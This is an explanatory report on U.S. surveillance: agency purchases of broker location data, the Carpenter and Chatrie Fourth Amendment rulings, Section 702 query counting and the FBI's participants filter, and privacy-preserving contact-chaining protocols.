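Public records don't show whether an agency has run such a search through several rounds, but investigators have started from a location. *Legal Loopholes and Data for Dollars* (Shenkman, Franklin and colleagues, 2021) quotes a court filing about the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The Justice Department said in the filing that it had location data for thousands of devices inside the building, from sources including Google and several data aggregation companies.

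### Which agencies bought data

The best official evidence concerns DHS, whose inspector general reported that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had bought phone location data without following the department's privacy policies (DHS OIG, 2023). The agencies had also not completed the privacy assessments that a 2002 law requires before an agency buys such technology.

According to Resch's account of the full report, CBP staff ran more than 55,000 queries in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, and ICE staff ran more than 16,000 in 2020. These figures don't show how many people the searches exposed, because one query can return every phone in an area. One CBP employee used the data to track coworkers.

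Resch also collected contract figures from procurement records, lawsuits and press reports.

| Buyer | What it bought | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drug Enforcement Administration | Venntel license, 2018, soon canceled | $25,000 |
| Secret Service | Babel Street, 2019 | over $600,000 |
| CBP | Venntel, 2019 and 2020 | over $2 million |
| CBP | Babel Street renewal, 2020 | nearly $3 million |
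| A wing of the Iowa Air National Guard | Locate X for one year | $35,000 |
| ICE | PenLink, 2025 | $2.3 million |

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued DHS for its records and received a small sample of the location data CBP had bought from Venntel. The sample contained about 336,000 location points. More than 113,000 of them came from one part of the Southwest over three days, or about 26 a minute.

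The acting privacy officer at DHS temporarily halted every project that used Venntel data because of unanswered legal and privacy questions. CBP later said it had ended its contract after fiscal year 2023, and in January 2024 ICE said it had stopped using such data. In the fall of 2025 ICE signed the contract with PenLink, whose Webloc tool searches phone locations and tracks devices over time. ICE had stopped voluntarily, so it could resume without asking Congress or a court.

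Military and intelligence agencies also bought data. The Brennan Center reports that the Defense Department bought detailed location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users worldwide, some of them Americans. U.S. Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X for overseas missions. The Brennan Center also says the government believes agencies can buy smartphone location data without a warrant, citing a memo about such data that the Defense Intelligence Agency sent to Senator Ron Wyden.

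The NSA bought records of internet traffic. The Project On Government Oversight's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole* identifies the main document on these purchases as a December 11, 2023 letter from the agency's director, Paul Nakasone, to Wyden. According to the Brennan Center, the purchases included metadata about communications entirely within the United States. Such metadata can show which computers exchanged data and when, much as a call record does for phones. No court order like the FISA court's two-hop order of 2004 governs metadata that the agency buys.

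The FBI's purchases are less clear. At a Senate hearing on March 18, 2026, Wyden asked the bureau's director, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel did not commit. He said, "We do purchase commercially available information," and added that this was lawful and had produced valuable intelligence. FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on ‘data broker loophole’ used by FBI* (2026) reports that a spokesperson later said Patel had not stated that the FBI was buying Americans' location data. That is accurate, but it doesn't rule out that the FBI was buying it. The bureau did not directly answer FedScoop's questions about audits and oversight.

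### The advisory panel and the 2024 framework

The intelligence agencies' own advisers were worried about these purchases. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, gave a panel ninety days to study how the agencies used "commercially available information", review existing privacy protections, and recommend when agencies should collect such data. The term is the official name for data the agencies buy. The panel delivered its report, ODNI (2022), in January 2022. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released a partly declassified version in June 2023, after pressure from Wyden and a records request from EPIC.

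The panel found that the agencies did not know how much data they were buying, what types it included or what they were doing with it (Baumohl, 2023, *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*). This is a basic obstacle to limiting chaining, because an auditor can't check how analysts search data that the agency has not listed.

The panel opposed a complete end to the agencies' data purchases, saying they could not "willingly blind" themselves to information that was for sale (The Washington Times, 2023). But it warned that purchased data could reveal people's "social connections" (CBS News, 2023) and give the government more power to look into private lives than the country's constitutional traditions allow.

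In May 2024 the intelligence agencies published a framework for handling purchased data. In the accompanying statement, ODNI (2024) explained that data people often don't consider sensitive can raise serious privacy concerns when agencies combine and analyze it with better tools. Contact chaining raises this problem because months of location points can reveal a great deal about someone's relationships, even though a single point reveals little.

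In March 2026, FedScoop reported that it was unclear whether the framework was still in place. Law enforcement agencies had not published similar rules. An agency can drop or rewrite a framework more easily than Congress can change a statute. Bills to require a warrant for these data purchases had not become law.

### *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*

In two robbery cases, the Supreme Court has held that the government conducts a search when it obtains phone location data from a company.

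In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating robberies at Radio Shack stores got court orders for Timothy Carpenter's cell-site records, which show the towers a phone has connected to. The orders required less evidence than a warrant. One phone company handed over 127 days of records, which put Carpenter's phone near four of the robberies.

The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven or more days of phone location records is a search and generally requires a warrant. The majority declined to extend the third-party doctrine of *Smith* and *Miller* to these records. It reasoned that they reveal far more than dialed numbers or bank records, and that people don't truly choose to share them, because a phone creates them automatically. The majority called its decision narrow and left *Smith* and *Miller* in place.

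The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) went further. On May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Video showed the robber apparently talking on a cell phone, but police had no suspect. They got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were in a given area at a given time. Google answered it in three steps:

1. It gave police anonymized locations for the 19 users whose phones had been within 150 meters of the credit union during a one-hour period.
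2. Police narrowed the list to nine users. Google provided two hours of locations for them, including places outside the area.
3. Police chose three users, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and then headed for a residential area.

The first two steps resemble what an analyst does with Locate X. The data came from Location History, a Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 meters.

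On June 29, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, found Location History more precise than cell-site records and just as easy to search after the fact. She also found it more clearly the user's own, because people consulted and edited it like a journal. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count. Kagan replied that even a short period can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that Fourth Amendment protection has never depended on whether an intrusion "goes too far".

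The government also argued that users had chosen to turn the service on. Kagan noted that Google repeatedly prompted users to turn it on and warned some that their phones would not "work correctly" without it, but did not tell them how often it would record their location. Nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires a similar choice, so accepting the government's argument could have removed protection from email and photos too.

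Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but would have dropped the "reasonable expectation of privacy" test. He considered the location data Chatrie's personal property, partly because Google's terms called it the user's information and let the user edit, export or delete it.

The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had heard it, without deciding whether the search was lawful. The Fourth Circuit must decide whether the warrant was specific enough and rested on probable cause at each step. In a concurrence, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have found at least the last two steps unconstitutional. The police had first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

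Chatrie may not benefit from the ruling. Courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant, and the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that this exception will apply. Google has also moved Location History onto users' devices, so it can no longer answer geofence warrants. The decision still matters for other apps that store their users' locations.

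In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito, joined in this part by Justice Clarence Thomas, called the decision an advisory opinion about an obsolete procedure. In a part that Justice Amy Coney Barrett mostly joined, he argued that *Carpenter* did not cover two hours of data that centered on a public place and that Chatrie had shared by turning on an optional service. Barrett added in a short dissent that she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter* itself.

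Alito also asked why location data should have more protection than bank records, Amazon purchases or Google searches, which can be just as revealing. The majority only partly answered this, explaining why location data differs from the dialed numbers in *Smith* and the bank records in *Miller* but giving no test for data that falls in between.

### Is buying the data also a search?

Neither case involved a purchase. Government lawyers read *Carpenter* as applying only when an agency compels a company to hand over records. On this view, a broker that sells data acts voluntarily, and the Fourth Amendment does not restrict what private companies collect or sell.

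Both sides can quote *Chatrie* in their favor. Kagan wrote in the introduction that police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand" location records, which fits the government's reading. The holding, however, refers to officers who "access" them. Kagan also wrote that phone users should not be treated as sharing private information "which then can be freely passed on to the government". This is harder for the government to explain, because a broker who sells the information to the government is passing it on.

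Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology compares the purchases to police paying a landlord for a key to a tenant's apartment. The comparison works if phone users keep a right to privacy in the broker's copy of their data, as tenants do in their homes. Whether they keep that right is the point in dispute, so the comparison illustrates the argument but doesn't prove it.

Senator Tom Cotton defended the purchases at the March 2026 hearing by saying that the FBI should be able to buy what anyone else can. He compared the data to trash left on the curb, which police may search without a warrant under a 1988 Supreme Court decision. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, replied that people lock their phones and that apps sell the data without the owners' knowledge. Eddington's argument is stronger, because people know when they have put out their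 trash.

It is also doubtful that the same data is for sale to everyone. Shenkman and colleagues reviewed about 150 documents on government contracts and related matters and found that agencies often used terms such as "publicly available" for information that a company had collected specifically for them and that no other customer could get. Cotton's argument is stronger for ordinary advertising data, which many companies receive. But the Brennan Center points out that companies that buy this data, unlike the government, can't arrest or deport anyone.

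ICE has also argued, in a legal memo that the ACLU obtained, that purchased data differs from the records in *Carpenter* because it carries advertising identifiers instead of names or phone numbers. This distinction is weak after *Chatrie*, where the Court treated the whole process as a search even though Google's first two batches of data had no names either.

The government's better argument is that broker data differs from Location History in other ways.

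| | Cell-site records in *Carpenter* | Location History in *Chatrie* | Venntel data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | an area of 1/8 to 4 square miles | about 20 meters | GPS coordinates in many cases |
| Average points per phone per day | 101 | about 720 | about 60 |
| Can the user view and edit it? | no | yes | no |
| How the government gets it | court order | warrant | purchase |

The figure of 60 comes from dividing Venntel's advertised 15 billion daily points by its 250 million devices. The FTC's complaint gives larger totals for Gravy and Venntel, about 17 billion daily signals from a billion devices, or about 17 per device. A typical phone's record in broker data may therefore be less complete than the records in either case, although some phones' records will be much fuller. This difference matters less because the Court refused to set a minimum amount of data in *Chatrie*.

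The user's lack of control is harder to assess. Tech Policy Press's *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* argues that courts should now ask whether a company is the intended recipient of someone's information or only its steward. Google looks like a steward of Location History, which it kept partly for the user. A broker keeps data for its own customers, so Gorsuch's property argument would be harder to apply to that data. But most people have never heard of Venntel, so it would be strange to conclude that they chose to share their movements with it.

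On balance, *Chatrie* makes it more likely that a court would treat the purchase of phone location data as a search. It gives much less support for treating the NSA's purchases of internet records the same way, because those records resemble the dialed numbers in *Smith*, which the Court again distinguished from location data. A contact chain through purchased internet metadata may therefore remain outside the Fourth Amendment even if courts restrict purchases of location data.

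Lower courts have begun to rule on related searches. In *Another Federal Judge Says Cell Tower Dumps Are Unconstitutional*, Cushing (2026) reports that a federal judge in Mississippi upheld a magistrate's refusal to approve four FBI warrants for tower dumps, which are records of every phone that connected to particular cell towers. That case also involved compelling companies to hand over data. Resch, writing after *Chatrie*, found no court that had squarely decided whether buying data is a search.

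One reason is that defendants seldom learn about the purchases. Locate X's published terms prohibited customers from citing its data in court or using it as the basis for a warrant or subpoena. As with Hemisphere, investigators can treat the result as a lead and then gather the evidence again another way. Resch suggests that defense lawyers look for cases in which the file doesn't explain how police knew where to find a suspect, and then ask about Venntel, Locate X and Webloc by name.

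## Counting searches of Section 702 data, 2018 to 2026

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. The law sets no hop limit. The main protection for Americans whose messages end up in the data is a set of rules about searching it, and those rules work only if the agencies' software identifies and records each search.

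Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify to the FISA court what kinds of foreign intelligence they want, such as information about terrorism or foreign governments. Once the court approves, they can order communications companies to hand over a target's messages. The government can't target Americans this way, but it does get the messages Americans send to targets.

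### Finding a target's American contacts

Suppose the NSA targets Viktor, a foreigner abroad whom the FBI is also investigating, and Viktor exchanges emails with Ana, an American. Everyone in Viktor's collected mail is one hop from him, so an analyst who sorts the mail by participant gets a one-hop contact chain along with the text of the messages.

The analyst can also start by searching for Ana's address. The search returns Ana's messages with every target, so it shows which targets are one hop from Ana. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) gives the example of a terrorist's phone found on a foreign battlefield. An analyst searches the Section 702 data for all fifty numbers in the phone's contact list at once. A match can lead from the phone's owner through a contact to a second target, two hops away. The analyst may keep searching as long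 as each search meets the legal standard.

The FBI can search messages from only about 3 percent of targets, those relevant to its open national security investigations. The CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) also see only part of the collection.

### The FBI's rules for a query

The agencies define a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" stored Section 702 data, whether contents or metadata. It is a U.S. person query if a term is reasonably likely to identify a specific U.S. person, which can be a company. A query must have a foreign intelligence purpose, be supported by specific facts suggesting that it will find foreign intelligence, and be designed to avoid retrieving unrelated material. The few exceptions include searches for evidence that prosecutors must disclose to a defendant.

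In 2018 Congress required the agencies to record every U.S. person term they used to search Section 702 data. That year the FISA court found that the FBI's repeated improper queries and poor records violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign among the people the FBI has improperly searched for.

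The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 turned several of the FBI's own reforms into law and added others:

- Before a U.S. person query, FBI staff must write down the facts that justify it.
- A supervisor or an FBI attorney must approve it in advance, except in an emergency. Queries about politicians and journalists need the approval of the bureau's deputy director.
- An attorney must approve any batch of queries that someone runs together.
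- The Justice Department must audit every U.S. person query within 180 days. The act set this duty to end by April 20, 2026, but the inspector general urged the department to continue.
- The FBI may not search solely for evidence of a crime, except to deal with a threat to life or to meet its obligations in a court case.

The audits found that 98.66 percent of the FBI's U.S. person queries in the first year complied fully. Most of the errors were administrative, such as typing mistakes.

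### What the yearly counts include

| Twelve months ending in November | U.S. person terms the FBI searched for |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The recent FBI figures are counts of distinct search terms, not of searches or people. If an agent searches for Ana's address every day for a month, the count rises by one, no matter how many messages the searches return. The NSA, the CIA and NCTC together reported 7,724 terms for 2025, but that figure excludes NSA searches that cover only metadata, which are the most useful kind for contact chaining.

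The count also excludes searches that start from a foreigner, even if they return many Americans' messages. The NSA runs such searches to check whether foreigners applying to travel to the United States have connections to terrorism or drug trafficking.

A software change or a single user can greatly affect the total. Until the summer of 2021, the FBI's search screen included Section 702 data unless the user opted out. The bureau then reversed this default, and U.S. person queries fell by 93 percent from the first half of the year to the second. But almost all of the first-half queries came from several huge batches run by one user, concerning potential victims of a Russian cyber threat, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the new default.

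PCLOB stressed that the FBI's count of searches had fallen by 87 percent since 2023, while Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reported a 35 percent increase over the year before. The long decline probably reflects fewer unnecessary searches, but Justice Department officials also suspect that paperwork, frequent audits and fear of discipline discourage agents from searching. They have heard that some FBI staff now read through the data by hand instead. This could expose more Americans' messages than a search would, and it isn't included in the count.

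The audits also depend on FBI staff labeling their queries correctly, because the department is required to audit only those the bureau identifies as U.S. person queries. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) cites a quarterly report with 2,275 U.S. person queries and another 56 that staff had wrongly recorded as not involving a U.S. person.

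### The participants filter

The searches that the FBI's software did not record at all were a much bigger problem than labeling errors. Since 2014, the bureau's main system for Section 702 data had included a tool called the participants filter. After running a search, an analyst could open a menu of people who had communicated with the targets and pick one to read that person's messages. The menu also showed how often each participant appeared in the results, so it was in effect a list of the targets' one-hop contacts and the strength of each connection. For example, an analyst who had searched for Viktor might see Ana listed with 40 messages.

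The Justice Department lawyers who oversee the FBI's searches have no access to this system, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it. During a field office review in August 2024, they noticed the filter and suspected that each choice from the menu was a new query. They told the FISA court and began to investigate.

In February 2025 they concluded that using the filter was a query, because the system ran a new search with the chosen participant's account as the search term rather than just sorting the results it already had. Picking Ana was therefore a U.S. person query, but the software had not recorded it or prompted for a written reason or prior approval. The FBI switched the filter off that month.

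The FISA court described the problem in its opinion of March 18, 2025, which approved the program's procedures for another year. The court noted that the Justice Department had no historical data for checking past uses. Later that year the FBI rebuilt the filter so that each use brings up the standard prompts and is logged as a query. The department approved the new version, and the FBI switched it back on.

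The opinion also discussed automated searches. Automatic alerts in an FBI system, which marked messages for administrative purposes, may have involved queries. An NSA system could search Section 702 data with identifiers the agency was targeting under Executive Order 12333, without confirming that each search met the query standard. The government argued that its policies under the order were narrow enough that every such search would have a proper foreign intelligence purpose. The court did not think the information it had received fully supported this argument, and asked for more.

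### Did the filter do any harm?

PCLOB's staff, who wrote the report because the board no longer had enough members to vote on one, considered the privacy risks "likely to have been minimal" because the filter almost always showed a subset of what the first search had already returned. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, welcomed the staff's account for demystifying the debate. The Justice Department's assessment gives the staff's account some support. The department thought that if the first search was proper, most of the filter searches would probably have met the query standard too.

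The Brennan Center argued that the FBI had been systematically violating the 2024 act. Nobody counted or audited the filter searches, so the Center considered the real number of U.S. person queries in 2024 unknown and probably unknowable, and warned against taking the high compliance rate at face value.

The Brennan Center is right about the counts. Even light use of the filter would have been enough to distort them. If 100 FBI employees had each picked one new American a week, they would have searched for 5,200 people in a year, nearly as many as the 5,518 terms the bureau reported. Part of the increase in 2025 may also come from searches made with the rebuilt filter, which are now counted.

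PCLOB is right that the FBI gained access to few additional messages, but access is only part of the intrusion. A search for Viktor might return 10,000 messages, and an analyst might never read the 40 from Ana, but the filter puts those 40 on one screen. The FISA court treats searching for a particular American as a "further, post-acquisition intrusion" on that person's privacy, and the rules on reasons and approval exist for such searches.

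The Brennan Center overstates the evidence when it calls the filter an "evasion" of the 2024 act. The tool was ten years old by 2024 and predated the 2018 law that first required the agencies to record U.S. person terms. The Justice Department found no information affirmatively showing that anyone had used it for prohibited searches, but it was unlikely to find any without records.

### The secret opinion of March 17, 2026

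A year later the FISA court renewed the program's procedures again and, according to press reports, objected to additional filtering tools. The government had still not released the opinion in late November 2026, so the public knows about its contents only from those reports and officials' statements.

Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said the judge had raised concerns about filters that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use on the raw data. The American Prospect (2026) quotes a similar account from the *New York Times*. The Daily Caller News Foundation, also citing the *Times*, reported that the ruling limited the use of such tools and that the Justice Department was appealing.

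The Brennan Center concluded from the press coverage that the FBI had been using a second filter without following the 2024 rules, "seemingly with DOJ's blessing", and that the NSA and the CIA had similar tools. If so, the 2025 counts for all three agencies are too low. PCLOB's report came out two weeks after the opinion, but it can't resolve the question because it covers only procedures that the court had approved by 2025.

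The government has committed in its documentation to review significant opinions for release within 180 days, a period that ended on September 13. In an October letter, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law by keeping the ruling secret and demanded an explanation by November 6 (*Senators*, 2026, summarizing reporting by WIRED). Laperruque (2026) made the same accusation in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, and EPIC has sued for the opinion.

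### When is a click a query?

An analyst can learn about Viktor's contact with Ana in several ways, and only some of them are clearly U.S. person queries.

| What the analyst does | Does it count as a U.S. person query? |
|---|---|
| Searches for Ana's address | Yes |
| Searches for Viktor, then picks Ana in the FBI's filter | Yes, but the FBI did not record it before 2025 |
| Searches for Viktor and scrolls down to Ana's messages | No |
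| Searches for Viktor and has a language model summarize Viktor's American contacts | Unclear |

The last row is hypothetical. A program that summarizes every message in a set of results may pick out Ana without anyone entering a term for her, and the definition of a query requires a term.

The Justice Department's conclusion about the filter depended on how the FBI had built its system. A menu that looked identical but only hid some of the results already on the screen might have counted as sorting. An analyst could not see the difference, and the department took about six months to establish it. The dispute over the NSA's alert list had also depended on a technical detail, whether records counted as archived.

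Rules that count queries are harder to audit than hop limits, because an auditor can recount hops from the call records but can't count searches that the software never logged. A more reliable rule would cover any step that singles out one American's messages, however the software performs it. It would also require the system to log actions that nobody yet regards as queries, so that auditors could review them if the legal interpretation changed.

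### *Hasbajrami* and the question of a warrant

The definition of a query would matter even more if each query needed a warrant. In December 2024, federal judge LaShann DeArcy Hall in New York ruled that the FBI's warrantless Section 702 searches for information on Agron Hasbajrami had violated the Fourth Amendment. Common Dreams and other outlets reported the decision when the court unsealed it the next month. According to The Intercept (2025), the government had searched for Hasbajrami dozens of times.

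Hasbajrami stayed in prison despite the ruling. The judge had refused on separate grounds to exclude the evidence, according to Patrick Toomey of the ACLU, quoted in TheBlaze. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes it as requiring a warrant only for certain queries.

The FISA court, by contrast, asks whether the program as a whole is reasonable and does not require each U.S. person query to pass its own constitutional test. It repeated this position in March 2025, three months after the *Hasbajrami* decision. Under this approach, a filter that hides some queries is a defect in the procedures that the government can fix. If courts required a warrant for each query, every unrecorded use of the filter might have been an unconstitutional search.

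### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, after Congress extended an April deadline by about two months. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) attributed the lapse to inaction in Congress. Mike Masnick, in Masnick and Cushing's *backdoor searches* on Techdirt, blamed President Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill that could not pass.

Collection did not stop. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the law allows it to continue until the court's yearly approval runs out, and that companies must still hand over data. The court gave its approval on March 17, 2026, in a secret opinion that reportedly criticizes the agencies' filters, and that approval allows the program to continue until March 2027.

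In November 2026 the director of national intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, wanted to do so before newly elected members took their seats. One option was to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Baratta (2026) wrote in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the program instead.

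Privacy groups opposed including Section 702 in the defense bill and wanted Congress to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages. On November 18 it was still undecided whether the bill would include Section 702, and an account published on December 4 reported no later decision.

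## Software designs that enforce a limit on chaining

The FBI's software did not treat use of the participants filter as a search, so the rules on searches were not applied to it. Since 2015, computer scientists have worked on designs in which the software enforces a limit on chaining or produces evidence that outsiders can use to check whether an agency kept to one.

### What software could and could not replace

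After the Snowden disclosures, President Obama asked whether software could let intelligence agencies replace bulk collection with collection on chosen targets. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) concluded that it could do so only in part. An agency that identifies a suspect today may want to know whom the suspect called last year, and it can find out only if someone kept the records. Phone companies' own files, data from earlier targeted collection and faster ways of adding new targets could fill some of the gap. The council took no position on whether the remaining information justified the loss of privacy, so its finding does not contradict PCLOB's advice to end the bulk program.

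The council was more hopeful about controlling how analysts use the data. In its design, a barrier isolates the records, and a program called the guard controls the only way in. The guard checks each query against the rules and logs it with its results. An agency could publish the rules and the guard's code while keeping the queries secret, much as cryptographers publish their methods and hide only the keys.

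A hop limit needs this kind of guard. Many databases tag each record with a list of who may see it, but a tag can't enforce a two-hop rule, because the same record may be two hops from one seed and five from another. The guard can require evidence for each result. To return Ana as a direct contact of Sam, the suspect in the earlier example, the database would have to supply a record of a call between them. To return Dina, it would have to supply two records, one linking Sam to Ana and one linking Ana to Dina. This evidence shows that everyone the search disclosed is within the limit, but the search may still have missed other people within it.

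The guard cannot control results once they reach an analyst. Analysts copy results into spreadsheets, combine them with other data and share them. The National Research Council pointed out that if 200 analysts each run a query that returns 50 items, one of them may end up with all 10,000. The council thought tracking data through commercial software in such detail was impractical. It expected that within five years agencies could deploy most of the controls it described, but left the decision to policymakers.

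### Searching for targets while protecting everyone else

The council's ideal was a search that shows analysts information only about targets. *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search*, published by Kearns, Roth and colleagues in January 2016, presents an algorithm that returns only a list of confirmed targets. Even such a list can expose someone who is not on it. Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* gives the example of a patient with a stigmatized disease who has talked to an uncle who specializes in the disease and to a small-town doctor. If police arrest both for fraud related to the disease, neighbors may guess that the patient is the link between them.

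The algorithm starts with a complete network and one known target:

1. It has the agency investigate the target's contacts. Whenever a contact turns out to be a target, the agency investigates that person's contacts too, until it has found the whole connected group.
2. It scores everyone not yet investigated by how many contacts they share with the targets found so far.
3. It adds a random number to each score, and the agency investigates people from the highest score down until it finds another target.
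4. It returns to step 1 with the new target.

The random numbers hide the influence of any one innocent person. Let *G* and *G*′ be two versions of the network that differ only in the contacts of one person who is not a target. For any set of possible results *S*, the algorithm *A* guarantees that

Pr[*A*(*G*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*A*(*G*′) ∈ *S*]

Changing or deleting all of an innocent person's contacts can't make any result more than *e*^ε times as likely. This guarantee is a variant of differential privacy, whose usual form protects everyone equally and so would also hide the targets. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

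At the noise level Kearns and colleagues tested, a search that finds *k* separate groups of targets has a multiplier of *e*^((*k*−1)/20). For four groups, the multiplier is 1.16, so the patient's contacts could make a particular list of arrests at most 16 percent more likely. For fifteen groups, it is about 2.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 235,710 film actors, linked if they had appeared in the same film, and on 956,043 scientists, linked if they had written a paper together. They created the targets by simulating an infection spreading through the network. When most targets belonged to one large group, the algorithm found almost as many as a version without noise, and the multiplier leveled off at 1.17. The algorithm fell further behind when the targets formed several medium-sized groups, because the noise slows the search for each new group. When all the groups were small, both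 versions mostly examined innocent people and found few targets, and the version with noise found slightly fewer. This last case most resembles the lone attackers and small plots of the 2010s.

The guarantee covers what the results reveal, not whom the agency investigates. An agency could achieve perfect privacy in this sense (ε = 0) by ignoring the network and investigating the entire population. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that each investigation is an intrusion and that making the results more private can mean investigating more people. They also assume that investigations are secret and never reach the wrong conclusion.

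The algorithm also does not limit hops, since step 2 scores everyone. Measuring closeness over longer distances also requires far more noise. One innocent person can change a target's count of shared contacts by at most 1, but if nobody has more than 75 contacts, that person could change the number of paths of up to three steps by as many as 2 × 75² = 11,250.

### A chain that no agency can read alone

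*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) describes a different design, which enforces the hop limit directly. The phone companies keep the call records, and several government agencies can trace a chain through those records in encrypted form. Each company holds only its own customers' calls, including those to customers of other companies.

The agencies first agree on a warrant (*x*, *k*, *d*), where *x* is the seed, *k* is the maximum number of hops and *d* is a cap on contacts. The search continues through a number other than the seed only if that number has at most *d* contacts. Suppose the warrant names Sam's number, two hops and a cap of 100, and Ben's garage has exchanged calls with 500 more customers than the earlier example listed. The search would not continue through the garage's number, because it has more than 100 contacts.

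1. The agencies encrypt Sam's number so that only Sam's phone company can read it, and all of them sign the request. The company ignores any request that lacks a signature.
2. The company returns Sam's number, encrypted with the keys of all the agencies. It also returns the numbers of Ana, Ben and Carl, each encrypted so that only that person's own company can read it.
3. The agencies forward these three numbers, still unreadable to them, to the right companies. Each company responds in the same way and states how many contacts the number has.
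4. Ben's number has more than 100 contacts, so the agencies discard them. Ben stays on the list, but the garage's customers do not join it through Ben.
5. The agencies forward the contacts of Ana and Carl. The companies return these numbers encrypted with the agencies' keys, and the search ends because it has reached two hops.

| Source of the entries | People on the encrypted list |
|---|---|
| The warrant | Sam |
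| Sam's contacts | Ana, Ben, Carl |
| Ana's contacts | Sam, Carl, Dina |
| Ben's contacts | none, because Ben is over the cap |
| Carl's contacts | Sam, Ana, Emil |

The list has ten entries for six people because the protocol does not remove repeats. Without the cap, it would also have included Farah and the 500 other customers. Under the 2015 law, the NSA often could not recognize a hub until its contacts had arrived in readable form. With this protocol, the hub's contacts arrive encrypted, and the agencies discard them.

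The agencies now know how many entries the list has, how many hops away each one is and, in the basic version, which company serves it. A second version hides the company. No agency can read a phone number on the list unless all of them help decrypt it. The researchers intend them to do this only for numbers that also appear in other evidence. In the "High Country Bandits" case, the FBI caught a bank robber by finding the one phone that had been near three banks when they were robbed, but it had to collect about 150,000 people's phone numbers to find it.

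Suppose the agencies have an encrypted list of 4,000 phones that were near a bomb-making site, and only Emil's is also on Sam's list. Each agency in turn replaces its layer of encryption on both lists with a temporary one that always turns the same number into the same code. The agencies can then see that one code appears on both lists, but not whose it is. If there were far more matches than expected, any agency could stop the process by deleting its temporary key. Otherwise, they decrypt the match and learn Emil's number without learning Ana's, Ben's, Carl's or Dina's.

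Segal and colleagues tested the contact chaining on a Slovak social network of 1.6 million users, using four servers to simulate phone companies and three to simulate agencies.

| Encrypted numbers returned | Running time |
|---|---|
| 937 | 6.9 seconds |
| 27,338 | 110 seconds |
| 149,535 | 10.4 minutes |

Comparing lists with a total of 150,000 entries took another 10.5 minutes. At the average speed of 197 numbers per second, a three-hop search covering about 428,000 people, the number PCLOB assumed, would take about 36 minutes. Real phone companies' databases are larger and might respond more slowly, but an application to the FISA court could take weeks, so speed is not a serious objection.

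The bigger problem is that the protocol protects people only if the companies and agencies follow it and at least one agency refuses to join the others in misusing it. The researchers suggest three agencies, one for each branch of government. Three agencies that all answered to the president would be a weaker check.

### Limiting people instead of hops

Because the agencies can count matching codes before decrypting anything, they could also limit how many people a warrant exposes. Segal and colleagues mention such a restriction for comparing lists. The same restriction could apply to the chain itself. A search would add only complete hops and stop before a hop that would bring the total above, say, 2,000 different people.

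| The suspect's contacts | Two hops | Two hops, not through hubs | At most 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 people, each with 8 new contacts | 72 | 72 | 584 (three hops) |
| 40 people, each with 40 new contacts | 1,640 | 1,640 | 1,640 (two hops) |
| The same, but one is a pizza parlor with 5,000 customers | 6,600 | 1,600 | 40 (one hop) |

With a plain two-hop limit, the search in the bottom row exposes about 92 times as many people as the search in the top row. The people limit prevents this, but it lets the search from the quietest suspect reach strangers three hops away. It also stops the search in the bottom row at direct contacts because of one pizza order. Combining all three limits avoids both results, and the searches would return 72, 1,640 and 1,600 people.

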